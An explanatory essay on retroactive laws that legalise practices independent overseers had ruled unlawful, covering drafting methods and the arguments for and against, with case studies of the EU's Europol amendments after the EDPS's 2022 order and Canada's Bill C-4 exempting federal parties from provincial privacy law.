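# When legislatures retroactively legalise practices that independent overseers had ruled unlawful

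## How a legislature can make an unlawful practice lawful after the event

A legislature retroactively legalises a practice when it changes the law so that conduct that was unlawful at the time counts as lawful for the past as well as the future. Retrospective laws in general are more common than they may sound. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Retrospective Laws* (2019), two Australian academics, Andrew Palmer and Charles Sampford, found that the federal parliament had passed 99 between 1982 and 1990, though their count includes every kind of retrospective law, not only those that legalise an unlawful practice.

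RNZ's *Turning back time through law* (2026) reports a New Zealand dispute that shows the usual sequence. The welfare ministry paid benefits to people waiting for accident compensation, then made them repay their supplementary assistance when the compensation arrived. The High Court found that no legislation supported those demands. In February 2026 the government introduced a bill to make the demands lawful, including those already made. The minister, Louise Upston, said the bill would only write a longstanding policy into law. The Labour opposition supported it at first reading because the ruling let people collect twice, while the Greens said the government should fix the slow claims system instead.

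In that dispute a court made the finding, but often an overseer is the first to find a practice unlawful. An overseer is a public body, independent of the government of the day, that checks whether others obey the law and can issue findings or orders. Examples are data protection authorities, ombudsmen, regulators and specialist appeals bodies. Some overseers can issue binding orders, which the body concerned must obey unless a court sets them aside, while others can issue only advisory findings, which that body may lawfully decline to follow. An AI auditor is any public or private body that independently checks AI developers or AI systems against legal or agreed requirements. It is an overseer in this sense only if it is public and independent of the government.

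A retroactive law changes the legal effect of acts done before the legislature passed it. Some lawyers define the word more narrowly. The Australian Law Reform Commission follows the Canadian scholar Elmer Driedger, who called a statute "retroactive" if it operates as of a time before its enactment and "retrospective" if it operates only for the future but attaches new consequences to a past event. If parliament passes a tax on Tuesday that applies to Monday's sales and is payable on Friday, Driedger would call the tax retrospective. Many official documents use "retrospective" for both. The broad sense of "retroactive" is more useful here because a government can make an unlawful practice lawful after the event without backdating anything.

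### The drafting methods

Suppose a national rail operator has photographed every passenger's face since 2020 without legal power to do so, and a data protection authority has ordered it to stop and erase the pictures. A legislature that wants to save the scheme can do so in at least six ways, and can combine them in one Act.

The simplest method is a validation law, which retroactively declares past acts lawful or valid. Such a law might read, "Every photograph that the operator took before this Act is lawful and has always been lawful." Australia's Native Title Act 1993 uses almost this wording for past acts that native title might have made invalid. France has used validation laws heavily. The Sénat's *Le régime juridique des validations législatives* (2006), a study by the legal research staff of the French upper house, counted between a few and about twenty a year over the preceding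 decade, most of them within laws on other subjects. French legislators had validated mortgage contracts, military promotions and martial-arts grades, and in 2000 even contracts that the state electricity and gas companies had not yet signed.

A deeming clause requires courts to treat something as true, such as that a rule has been in force since an earlier date. One might read, "Courts must treat section 4, which permits photography in stations, as having been in force since 1 January 2020." The clause doesn't need to declare earlier photographs lawful, because courts must treat the operator as having had the power to take them. In *Retroactive Law* (2004), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron examines a New Zealand example from August 2003. A minister, Harry Duynhoven, had regained Dutch citizenship, and under the Electoral Act a member who did that lost his seat. A parliamentary committee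 found that the rule applied. Parliament then took three days to suspend the rule, "as if section 4 of this Act had come into force" a year earlier. The technique is the same, although the committee consisted of politicians rather than independent overseers and Duynhoven had broken no prohibition. Waldron stresses that such a clause changes the status of the past event, and that many other rules depend on that status.

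A transitional provision says how a new law applies to situations that began under the old one. Here it might read: "The operator may keep and use any photograph that it holds on the day this Act begins." The clause leaves the original photography unlawful but lets the operator keep what it gained. New Zealand's official drafting guidelines, in the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Affecting existing rights, duties, and situations and addressing past conduct*, treat transitional provisions as routine, give the harmless example of employment that continues under a new employer, and place them all in the first schedule of an Act. A clause that saves an unlawful database or a stock of invalid permits is easy to miss there among clauses that nobody objects to.

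Legislators can also leave the practice unlawful but reduce what the operator must pay for past breaches. A provision might read, "For breaches before this Act, the authority may impose a fine of no more than 1,000 euros." Criminal law has a similar rule under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which entitles offenders to benefit from a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. But that rule concerns punishment by the state, so it doesn't justify reducing the compensation the operator owes passengers.

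Immunity from suit blocks compensation directly: "No person may bring or continue a claim over a photograph that the operator took before this Act." The words "or continue" extend the immunity to lawsuits already begun. Some legislatures add a pending-case exception, which exempts those lawsuits from the retroactive law. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee suggests that the cut-off might be the day the bill enters parliament, since people have notice of the change from that day.

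The last method is to take away the overseer's power, with a clause such as "The data protection authority has no power over the operator's photographs, and its existing orders about them lapse." The first half of that clause applies only to the future, but the second cancels orders already made. Ministers don't have to defend the photographs on their merits.

### Neighbouring changes, and why a final judgment is harder to undo

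Most legislation applies only to future conduct. If parliament authorises the rail photographs from next month, the order about the old pictures stands, and passengers keep any claims they had for the earlier years. The legislature has decided that the law should be different, but the overseer's finding of a breach under the old law still holds.

A successful appeal can also make a past practice lawful, because the judges decide that the overseer misread the law in force at the time and the practice was never unlawful. Courts sometimes change the law retroactively too. Waldron points out that judges who replace a common-law rule apply the new rule to the party in front of them, who had relied on the old one. But in court, both sides have argued the point before a tribunal with no stake in the outcome, and passengers can't expect that when a legislature passes a bill.

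A legislature can also reverse a court judgment, as the New Zealand welfare bill would. The standard British example is the War Damage Act 1965, which reversed the House of Lords' decision in favour of the Burmah Oil company. Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliaments reversal of the Supreme Courts judgment in R v Adams* defends this power as a pillar of the British constitution, and adds that it would be useless without retroactive effect, since a law that applied only to the future would leave the disputed decision standing.

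Court judgments have a protection against retroactive laws that overseers' findings mostly lack. In France, the Constitutional Council has held since 1980 that neither parliament nor government may overturn court decisions, so a validation law must leave final judgments intact. The House of Lords Constitution Committee says in *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) that a retroactive measure should not take from individuals "the benefit of a judgment already obtained". In *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, would allow departures from a final judgment only for substantial and compelling reasons, and says legislators should not interfere in pending cases either.

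These standards rest on the separation of powers between legislature and judiciary, and an overseer is usually not part of the judiciary. A constitution may not protect an advisory finding at all, because the body concerned was always free to ignore it. A binding order has a stronger claim to protection. The Venice Commission says that the state must honour legitimate expectations it has raised, including through individual decisions by public authorities, but that vital public interests can override this principle. A government therefore seems to do best to act after the overseer has ruled and before any court has given final judgment. Claimants at that stage may have human rights arguments about their pending cases, but they do not yet have a judgment to defend.

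### The arguments for and against

Both sides quote the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he called the retroactive statute a "monstrosity" but accepted that when things go wrong a legislature may have to legislate retroactively to "pick up the pieces".

Retroactive validation is easiest to justify when it corrects a drafting error. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee accepts validation of matters that people generally understood and intended to be lawful but that a technical error made unlawful. If thousands of marriages turned out to be void because a form omitted a signature line, hardly anyone would object to the legislature validating them. The dispute is nearly always about whether the defect was of this sort. Under the Australian Law Reform Commission's test, a law that restores an earlier understanding is more acceptable if that understanding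 was widely held and uncontested. An overseer's objection is some evidence that it was not, particularly if the overseer had been objecting for years. The claim that a defect was only a drafting error can also be wrong on the facts. The New Zealand lawyer Paul Rishworth, in *Legislation that overrides judgments or interferes in court proceedings*, reproduces a 2016 ruling on a British Act that had validated penalties on jobseekers. The Court of Appeal refused to call the defect a mere drafting slip, because Parliament and the minister had meant claimants to have the safeguards that officials then failed to apply.

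Governments also argue that the liability is out of proportion to the fault. A small omission, repeated across a million contracts, can produce a bill that no one intended and a windfall for people who suffered no loss. French constitutional judges accepted a similar argument in 1996, when mass litigation threatened the balance of the banking system. The argument deserves weight where the harm is trivial, but it supports capping liability more readily than declaring that nothing unlawful happened.

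French governments have most often justified validation as necessary to keep a public service running, including universities, urban transport and tax collection. Rishworth describes a New Zealand case where it is easy to sympathise with validation, because a wastewater plant had already been built and somebody had to pay for it. Kaipara District Council had not followed the statutory procedure when it levied property taxes to repay the borrowing for the plant. Ratepayers sued, and Parliament validated the taxes in 2013. Two of the three appeal judges saw nothing objectionable in validation as such, and thought Parliament was the right place to correct a council's errors.

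The first objection to such laws is that people arrange their affairs around the law as it is. Waldron notes that the holder of a right counts on its protection even if the law never required that person to do anything. The strength of this objection depends on the person. The rail passengers probably did not plan their journeys around the law on photographs, but a passenger who has paid a lawyer and filed a claim has clearly relied on it. Defenders of retroactive laws reply, correctly, that forward-looking laws upset expectations too, but those laws leave people time to adjust.

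The harm to equality before the law is easier to overlook. Waldron answers the claim that a purely beneficial law harms nobody by pointing out that a benefit to one company is a disadvantage to its rivals. A rival that spent money to obey the rule has spent it for nothing. Claimants are also treated unequally, since those who reached judgment early may keep their money while others with identical claims get none. The British government defended its jobseekers Act by arguing that only the undeserving would lose by it, and the Court of Appeal replied that the rule of law exists for them too.

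Curative statutes can also weaken the overseer's authority. Fuller wrote that the threat of such statutes "robs every law on the books of some of its significance". The damage is probably worse for an overseer than for the law at large, because an overseer's authority depends on little besides the expectation that its findings will stand. Waldron adds that curative statutes often cover up an administrative irregularity and deprive citizens of the remedies for it.

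The prospect of retroactive legalisation gives companies an incentive to break the law and wait for the legislature to legalise the breach. Suppose a company can comply for 10 million euros, or breach the rule and face a 50 per cent chance that an overseer will catch it, with a liability of 40 million. The expected cost of the breach is 20 million, so compliance is cheaper. If the company also expects a 60 per cent chance of a legislative rescue, the expected cost falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 40, or 8 million, and the breach becomes cheaper. The arguments from liability and continuity both grow stronger as the unlawful practice grows, so a lawbreaker who expects a rescue has reason to expand quickly. It is hard to know how often anyone reasons this way. A legislature can weaken the incentive by confining the rescue to honest technical errors and leaving some penalty in place.

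### What to ask of each case

The balance of these arguments depends on facts that vary considerably between laws. Five questions cover most of them.

- Was the finding binding? A government that overrides an order has cancelled a legal duty. One that legislates after an advisory finding may only have settled an open question, and may even have acted on the overseer's advice.
- Who gained? The answer may be the state itself, a private company, or a large number of people who had done nothing wrong, such as the holders of defective permits.
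- How long did the law take? Speed counts both ways. Delay gives people time to rely on the finding and to sue. Haste costs scrutiny, and the House of Lords Constitution Committee complained of exactly that about the jobseekers bill, which Public Law for Everyone's *Is it constitutional for Parliament to reverse a judicial decision* (2013) described as the executive using legislation to reverse a court's decision.
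- What happened to people already harmed? They may have kept their claims, received compensation under a separate scheme, or lost everything, and a pending-case exception may have divided them by the date on which they sued.
- Did a court review the law? Somebody must first have standing, the right to bring a particular challenge before a court, and an overseer may not have it. The court's powers matter as much. A British court that finds an Act in breach of human rights can issue a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the Act in force.

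## Europol's data on people with no established link to crime

Europol, the European Union's police agency, cannot conduct its own investigations. Instead, it analyses data from national police forces to look for links between cases in different countries. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks that Europol handles this data lawfully. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort or erase a large store of data that probably covered many people with no established link to any crime. Within a month the EU's legislators had agreed on two articles that allowed Europol to go on processing such data, including data it already held. The EDPS challenged the articles in court, and on 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice held that the EDPS had no right to bring the case.

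### Why Europol held data it had not sorted

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016) limits whose data Europol may analyse. According to the EDPS's *Decision on the retention by Europol of datasets lacking Data Subject Categorisation* (2022), the permitted groups are suspects, convicted offenders, people who police have reasonable grounds to believe will offend, and the contacts and associates of these three groups, as well as victims, witnesses and informants. Europol must work out which group each person in a dataset belongs to, a step known as data subject categorisation. It may not process data on anyone who belongs to none of them.

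The rule is easy to follow when a police force sends a list of suspects, and much harder when it sends everything on a seized phone or server. A copy of a suspected drug trafficker's phone, for example, will contain messages from accomplices, but also from a dentist, a landlord and the other parents at a school. In the years before the dispute, national forces sent Europol more and more bulk material, some of it too large for the agency's ordinary network. Analysts often did not know what a dataset contained until they began to extract the useful parts. Europol said it deleted whatever it could not categorise once extraction was complete, but it set no deadline for extraction. Analysts could therefore keep a dataset for years and return to it with each new lead. The stored data came to at least 4 petabytes, or 4 million gigabytes, according to a Guardian report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Europol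 ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data*.

The danger for the dentist is being mistakenly linked to a crime. Europol shares data with police in other countries and checks it against the data they send, so an error can spread widely. In its published questions and answers on the case, the EDPS (2022) warned that people could be wrongly linked to crime across the whole EU.

### The admonishment and the order

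Europol said in a statement, reprinted in *A data black hole*, that it had raised the problem itself by approaching the EDPS for guidance on 1 April 2019. The EDPS opened an inquiry on 30 April, and on 17 September 2020 it admonished Europol for breaching the regulation. In a speech later that month, the EDPS (2020) called the problem structural and said it had never issued an admonishment before. It chose not to order erasure at that stage because it thought Europol was better placed to find a remedy that would not damage police work.

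Europol began labelling the unsorted datasets, storing them in separate folders, restricting access to a few trained staff and reviewing the datasets every quarter. The EDPS asked for a time limit in April 2021, but Europol answered in June that a default limit did not suit its core business and would hamper live investigations. It also argued that criminal networks often operate for more than ten years, and that new information can show a previously unremarkable name to be relevant. By October 2021 Europol was asking the EDPS to wait, because legislators were already working on an amendment to the regulation. It offered to apply an interim limit based on what their drafts had in common. This was 12 months, plus up to six more in justified cases, with no fixed limit for data from specific ongoing investigations.

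On 3 January 2022, the EDPS notified Europol of a binding order. Europol had six months from receipt to categorise the people in any dataset that arrived from 4 January onwards, and 12 months to categorise those in the datasets it already held. It had to erase any data still uncategorised after these deadlines and report on its progress every three months. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said in a press release (EDPS, 2022) that six months should be enough to meet the needs of national police forces. The EDPS had no power to fine Europol for disobeying the order.

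The six-month limit is probably the weakest part of the order. The EDPS acknowledged that the regulation set no time limit for categorisation. It borrowed one from a neighbouring provision, which gives Europol six months to decide whether incoming data are relevant to its tasks, and reasoned that the two situations were comparable. Europol disagreed, and a court might have too. But Europol did not challenge the order in the EU courts within the two months allowed, so the order became final. By the time that period ended, around the beginning of March, Europol had little reason to sue because the legislators had already agreed to change the law.

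### How Articles 74a and 74b entered the regulation

The Commission had proposed the amendment on 9 December 2020, more than a year before the order, and the EDPS had welcomed it with some reservations. By January 2022, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, were close to a final text. IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) quotes the home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, as saying that the order's potential risk "is huge". Europol responded that the regulation set no explicit time limit and that erasing data after six months would impair its analysis of large datasets, according to Digital Watch's *EDPS orders Europol to erase personal data not related to crime*.

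France, which held the Council's presidency, proposed a new Article 74a to the other governments, and many of them welcomed it at a meeting on 19 January, sixteen days after the order. There is little doubt that the proposal was a response to the order. The Council of the European Union (2022) explained in a note of 24 January that the article would clarify the situation of data already in Europol's possession, particularly in the context of the EDPS decision of 3 January. Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2025), the Court of Justice's adviser on the case, quotes another passage of the note, in which the Council wrote that the order "confirms the need for a rapid adoption of the regulation".

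The negotiators agreed on the text on 1 February, 29 days after the order. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed it on 4 May, the Council followed on 24 May, and both signed it on 8 June. Luxembourg voted in favour, but in a declaration filed with the Council of the European Union (2022) it regretted the long storage periods for uncategorised data and named both transitional articles.

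The amended regulation took effect on 28 June 2022. The order's first six-month deadline would have expired about a week later, and the 12-month deadline in January 2023. Europol therefore never reached a date on which the order required it to erase a dataset under the old law.

### What the articles allow, and what became of the data

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022) made many changes to Europol's rules for the future, most of them unrelated to the order. Articles 74a and 74b deal with data Europol received before 28 June 2022.

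Article 74b gives Europol more time to sort its existing datasets. Campos Sánchez-Bordona notes that the order had allowed 12 months, while the new rules allow 18, which can be extended. This is more than Europol had asked for in October 2021, when it proposed 12 months and treated a further six as an exception.

Article 74a goes further by letting Europol use data on people outside the permitted groups, if it needs the data to support an ongoing criminal investigation and certain conditions are met. Under the Council's draft, a member state, the European Public Prosecutor's Office or Eurojust (the EU agency that coordinates national prosecutors) started the procedure by notifying Europol. The amended regulation calls such material "investigative data". In the definition that EU Monitor reproduces, the main test is whether the sender may lawfully process the data in its own investigation.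 The EDPS had ruled out this kind of exception in its order, on the ground that the 2016 regulation did not distinguish between data from ongoing investigations and other data.

Both articles are transitional provisions, like the clause that would let a rail operator keep photographs it had taken without legal power. Neither declares that Europol's earlier storage was lawful. They were retroactive in the broad sense, because they changed the consequences of a breach that the EDPS had already established. The Parliament denied in court that they were retroactive at all. Until then, Europol had to sort the old data within a fixed time or erase them, and the articles loosened that duty.

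Europol did delete some of the data. In July 2022 the EDPS asked Europol whether it still considered itself bound by the order. Europol replied on 22 August that it was still carrying out certain points, that it could not yet comment on what the position would be in January 2023, and that it had not applied the new articles to some datasets because it had already deleted them. Campos Sánchez-Bordona took the reply to mean that Europol had stopped implementing at least part of the order. His account gives no volumes, so it is hard to say how much of the data survived. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol's new mandate* described the order as annulled, which is close to the practical effect but not quite accurate, because nobody withdrew the order and no court set it aside.

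### Who may challenge an EU law

The EDPS sued the Parliament and the Council in September 2022 and asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul both articles. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets very different rules on standing for different kinds of claimants.

- Member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law. They do not have to show that it affects them.
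- The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions may sue to protect their own powers.
- Any other person or body that wants to challenge a law of this kind has to show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them.

Direct concern requires that the law itself change the claimant's legal situation and leave no discretion to whoever carries it out. A company is directly concerned by an EU law that bans its product, but generally not by one that permits national governments to ban it, since a government may decide not to. Individual concern means, roughly, that the law singles the claimant out.

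The EDPS checks how EU bodies handle personal data, much as the Court of Auditors checks how they handle money. Of the two, only the Court of Auditors may sue to defend its powers, because the treaty gives that right to a list of named bodies that leaves out the EDPS. The Court of Auditors and the Central Bank are "institutions" in the treaty's sense, while the EDPS was created by ordinary legislation. The General Court added that the drafters cannot simply have forgotten bodies that aren't institutions, because they included the Committee of the Regions, which isn't one. This is a sound reading of the text, but it gives little reason for the difference, given that the treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect the independence of data protection supervision.

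The EDPS tried to get round the list by citing a 1990 precedent, *Parliament v Council*. The treaty then gave the Parliament no right to seek the annulment of other institutions' acts. The Court of Justice allowed it to sue anyway, but only to protect its own powers, because the balance between the institutions would be upset if the Parliament could not defend those powers in court. The EDPS argued that its independence deserved the same protection. The Parliament and the Council replied that the treaty's wording was clear, and the Commission warned that every EU agency could make the same claim.

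### The litigation from 2022 to 2026

The General Court dismissed the case on 6 September 2023 without examining whether the articles were valid. It rejected the comparison with 1990 because the EDPS, unlike the Parliament then, could sue as an ordinary claimant if it met the conditions, but it found that the EDPS did not meet them. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Order of the General Court in Case T-578/22* (2023), gives the reasons. The articles had changed the rules that the EDPS enforces but not its powers. The EDPS could not rely on the damage to its order, because an administrative decision cannot affect the content of legislation. The articles also left Europol some discretion, so their effects were not automatic.

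The point about administrative decisions is correct but doesn't address the EDPS's complaint, which was that the statute was invalid. The EDPS had cited its order to show why the statute concerned it, not to argue that the order should prevail over a statute.

The EDPS appealed to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who gave the court an independent, non-binding opinion, agreed with the General Court that the EDPS had no special right to sue. But he thought it qualified as an ordinary claimant, even on a strict reading of the conditions. In his view, the General Court had ruled on the merits when it only had to ask whether the EDPS had plausibly explained how the articles affected its legal situation. He also doubted that Europol's discretion was the relevant one, because the articles had overridden a specific, final decision of the EDPS and left the EDPS no choice.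 He found individual concern easy to establish from the Council's note and the dates, which showed a response "tailored" to the order.

He said the EDPS might still lose. He wrote that it was arguable whether the articles were retroactive, and that a legislature does not generally infringe an authority's independence by changing the rules that authority applies. He proposed only that the case go back to the General Court for a hearing on the merits.

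The Court of Justice did not follow him, and its judgment of 17 November 2026 in case C-698/23 P upheld the dismissal. *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026), an article sharply critical of the ruling and written for a Swedish digital rights campaign, reports that the Court required the EDPS, unlike the EU's institutions, to show that the law directly affected its own legal position. The judges found that it did not, because the EDPS had formally lost none of its powers. *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* (Baldari, 2026) similarly stresses that the EDPS lacks the constitutional rank of an institution.

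If an overseer's legal position consists only of its powers, and not of the decisions it has made with them, a legislature that leaves those powers alone can cancel any of the overseer's orders without giving it grounds to sue. The ruling also weakens one argument against the EDPS. Campos Sánchez-Bordona had refused to extend the 1990 precedent partly because he thought the EDPS already had an effective remedy as an ordinary claimant in this very case, but the Court has now held that it didn't. The gap the EDPS complained of therefore looks real, at least for laws like this one. Legislators could not easily fill it, because adding the EDPS to the list in Article 263 would take a treaty amendment.

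Companies are in a stronger position. In February 2026 the same court considered whether WhatsApp could challenge a binding decision of the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities settle their disagreements. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) found that the decision was of direct concern to WhatsApp and sent the case back to the General Court for a ruling on the merits. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since WhatsApp was challenging a regulatory decision about its own conduct and the EDPS was challenging a statute. Still, an overseer may be unable to go to court when the legislature overrides its ruling, even though a company can do so when the overseer rules against it.

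### The legislators' case and the EDPS's reply

No court has heard full argument on whether the articles were justified, and the legislators had a reasonable case that they were meeting a genuine need. The EDPS itself accepted that police now gather evidence in bulk, that this had created a new problem for Europol, and that the agency needed some time to sort what it received. Agence Europe reported that member states regarded the data as crucial for fighting crime. The old regulation did not specify a time limit, and setting one is normally the legislature's job. The plan for a longer period also predated the order, so the legislators did not devise it to rescue Europol.

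The Parliament also argued that it had used its ordinary legislative power and had not affected the EDPS's independence. The Council feared that if this challenge were admissible, the EDPS could contest any data protection law, which would make the field difficult to reform.

The EDPS replied that it did not object to the new rules for the future, and it repeated this concession at the hearing in March 2025. It objected only to applying them to data already covered by a final decision. Its main worry was what it called "anticipatory obedience". A supervisor that has seen legislators override one order may soften or withhold the next to avoid the same humiliation. This is plausible, but the EDPS presented it as a risk, not as something that had happened. It would also be hard to document, because a decision never taken leaves no record.

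The concession seems important because it narrows the dispute to the old data. Operational need can justify a longer period for future datasets without justifying a change to the order on existing ones. To justify that change, the legislators had to show that 12 months was too short for the backlog. Europol asserted that it needed longer, and the EDPS asserted that 12 months was enough. The order contains no figures from either side on how long categorisation takes, so it is hard to say who was right. A narrower law could have extended the deadline only for datasets that a national force had tied to a named investigation. Article 74a does something like this, but Article 74b extends the period for the rest of the backlog.

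### What the judgment left undecided, and the remaining routes to court

The judgment does not mean that the articles are lawful. As Alexandersson points out, the Court decided only that the EDPS could not bring this action, not whether Europol's continued processing respects fundamental rights. The Court also left open whether the articles are retroactive in law and whether overriding a final order infringes a supervisor's independence.

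Other claimants could still raise these questions, though none is well placed to do so. A member state could have challenged the law without showing that the law affected it, but the two-month time limit expired in 2022. France, which had proposed Article 74a, intervened in the case to defend it.

A person who believes that Europol holds data on them can complain to the EDPS. If the EDPS refuses to order erasure because the new articles permit the processing, the complainant can challenge the refusal in the EU courts and argue that the articles are invalid. Article 277 TFEU allows this indirect challenge even after the two-month deadline for a direct challenge has passed. A defendant in a criminal trial could make a similar argument about evidence that had passed through Europol, and the national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. Both routes require people to know or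 suspect that Europol has handled their data, and the dentist in the trafficker's phone has no reason to suspect it. Defendants are more likely to find out, but many of them are suspects, whose data Europol was always allowed to process.

People can also sue Europol for damages, but recent claimants have failed. Courthouse News reported on two people facing drug prosecutions who had sought compensation from Europol and Eurojust. The judges dismissed their claims on the merits and not as inadmissible, and their lawyer took some comfort in this because it meant that courts can review what the agencies do. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Court (Eighth Chamber) of 12 March 2026* (2026) then rejected an appeal in a claim of this type, partly as manifestly inadmissible and partly as manifestly unfounded. One issue was whether the claimant had suffered any real damage,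 which will usually be difficult to prove for someone whose data was stored but never read.

### The 2026 proposal and the next dispute

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new Europol law. It would repeal the 2016 regulation (European Commission, *Subsidiarity Grid*, 2026). The Commission says Europol has to keep pace with technological change. According to the civil liberties group Statewatch, the proposal would let Europol search for data on people not linked to an investigation in order to decide whether the data are relevant. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) adds that the Commission describes some existing safeguards as administrative burdens. Bellaert, a legal scholar at Ghent University, is less alarmed about some of the new powers but finds that the proposal does not close the known gaps in Europol's accountability (*With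 greater power comes no extra accountability*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the EDPS faces new complaints about Europol. In May 2026, former Europol officials told journalists that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main network and outside the data protection rules. In July, the campaign group Front-LEX asked the EDPS to ban all such processing (*Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data*, Computer Weekly, 2026). In November, Oren (2026) reported in *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* that the EDPS had opened a new investigation into how Europol handles sensitive personal data. The outlet is obscure and the report needs confirmation, but if it is right, the events of 2022 have not noticeably deterred the EDPS from investigating Europol.

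The EDPS could therefore issue a new order against Europol while legislators are again negotiating Europol's rules, as it did in January 2022. They could respond with another transitional article, and after the November judgment the EDPS probably could not challenge the article itself.

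## Three Canadian laws that overrode privacy and information commissioners

Canada's federal and provincial privacy and information commissioners check how organisations handle personal data and whether public bodies answer requests for documents. Between 2015 and 2026, Canadian legislatures passed at least three retroactive laws on practices that a commissioner had ruled against. One exempted the federal political parties from provincial privacy rules, another closed the Ontario premier's phone logs to the public, and the oldest removed the records of an abolished gun registry from the access-to-information law. Two of the three helped the politicians who passed them, unlike the Europol articles, which helped a police agency.

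### The federal parties and British Columbia's privacy law

Canada's federal parties keep files on voters, which combine names from the electoral authority's voter lists with information from public sources, canvassing, phone calls and text messages. No federal privacy statute covers these files, because one of the two main statutes applies to government bodies and the other to commercial activity. For that reason, the federal privacy commissioner rejected a complaint against the parties in March 2021, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue sheets on Bill C-4*. Since 2018 the Canada Elections Act has required each party to publish a privacy policy, but it sets no minimum standard for how parties treat the data.

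British Columbia's stricter Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 2004, entitles people to see what information an organisation holds about them, how it has used that information and who has received it. In August 2019 three residents of the province asked the federal parties for these details. They suspected the parties of scoring voters as friendly or unfriendly and using the scores to target advertising. The parties described the data they held and referred the residents to their privacy policies. When the residents complained to the provincial commissioner, the parties argued that only federal law applied to them.

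The commissioner asked an outside adjudicator, David Loukidelis, whether the provincial Act applied, and he ruled on 1 March 2022 that it did. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants* (2024) sets out his reasoning. The Act covers unincorporated associations, and a party is one. A valid provincial law gives way if it conflicts with a federal law, frustrates a federal purpose or impairs the core of a federal power. Loukidelis found that the Act did none of these, partly because a party could write a single privacy policy that satisfied both laws. He accepted that Parliament could displace the provincial Act by legislating clearly, but found that it had not done so.

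His ruling decided only which law applied. The commissioner's office suspended its investigation when three of the parties went to court, so nobody determined whether they had broken the provincial Act. Bill C-4 therefore blocked an inquiry that might have found misconduct, but it did not erase an existing finding.

The judge, G.C. Weatherill, upheld the ruling on 14 May 2024. The parties had warned that mischief-makers could overwhelm them with requests during a campaign. Weatherill thought that answering requests would have at most a minimal effect on the parties' administration, and noted that complying with any law involves some burden.

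### From the 2023 amendment to the deeming clause in Bill C-4

Parliament had already tried to override the adjudicator. In June 2023 it used a budget bill, C-47, to add a section to the Canada Elections Act whose stated purpose was a "national, uniform, exclusive and complete regime" for the parties' data. A government member told the House of Commons that the section confirmed what Parliament had always intended. The parties then relied on the section in court.

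Weatherill held that the section did not take effect early enough to help them. Canadian courts let a legislature declare what an earlier law meant, and such a declaration can take effect from the day that law came into force. But the 2023 section described only its own purpose, so it could not take effect before June 2023. He agreed with the complainants that Parliament "could easily have added language" to make it retroactive.

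The parties appealed in June 2024, according to *B.C. Court decision*, a note on the case by the law firm MLT Aikins. On 5 June 2025, the government introduced Bill C-4. Most of the bill concerned the cost of living, but Part 4 set new rules for the parties' data. According to Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who has followed the bill closely, the appeal was due to be heard later that month.

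Part 4 supplied the language that the judge had found missing. It exempts federal parties from provincial and territorial privacy law, including any duty to show people their data or correct it. A deeming clause backdates the exemption. Under the clause, which the advocacy group BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association (FIPA) quotes in its analysis of the bill, the new sections "are deemed to have come into force on May 31, 2000", the day the Canada Elections Act received royal assent. British Columbia's Act took effect in 2004, so the exemption covers the whole period in which the provincial law could have applied to the parties.

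FIPA expected the clause to end pending complaints and extinguish claims over past handling of data. It would also block new requests for data that the parties had collected before the bill passed. The clause makes no exception for pending cases, although the three residents had by then been pursuing their requests for more than five years and had won before both the adjudicator and the judge.

### How Part 4 passed

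The bill spent six months in the House of Commons, where Part 4 received very little debate. It reached the Senate, the appointed upper house, in December 2025. The Senate sent the bill to its finance committee and allowed the legal affairs committee to study Part 4 separately, without power to amend it. The legal affairs committee heard all its witnesses on one day, 12 February 2026, in three meetings totalling six hours.

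The majority of that committee recommended removing Part 4, splitting it off for longer study or giving it an expiry date. The committee's later and fuller report, *Privacy Issues Regarding Federal Political Parties under the Canada Elections Act* (Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs, 2026), describes how senators then defeated a motion to delete Part 4 and another to add minimum privacy safeguards. On 26 February they adopted a sunset clause that would have ended the exclusive federal rules three years after royal assent, to give the government time to write better ones.

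The House rejected the amendment on 12 March. Its reasons were that Parliament should decide how federal parties communicate with Canadians, that the government planned further privacy rules, and that the Senate traditionally defers to the House on election law. Only one member, Elizabeth May of the Green Party, spoke on the motion, according to Geist's *Government Enacts Political Party Anti-Privacy Rules With Bill C-4 Royal Assent Sprint*. The House approved the motion without a recorded vote, the Senate accepted the decision, and the bill received royal assent the same day.

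### The case for one national regime

The government had a respectable argument for uniform rules. Officials from the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, told senators that federal parties should not have to follow a patchwork of provincial laws. The parties' lawyers pointed out that volunteers do most of the work and said it was unrealistic to expect them to apply as many as 14 overlapping statutes. They also argued that voters should have the same rights wherever they live, and that regulating how parties speak to voters amounts to regulating federal elections. Even the committee's critical majority agreed with the aim of a uniform regime.

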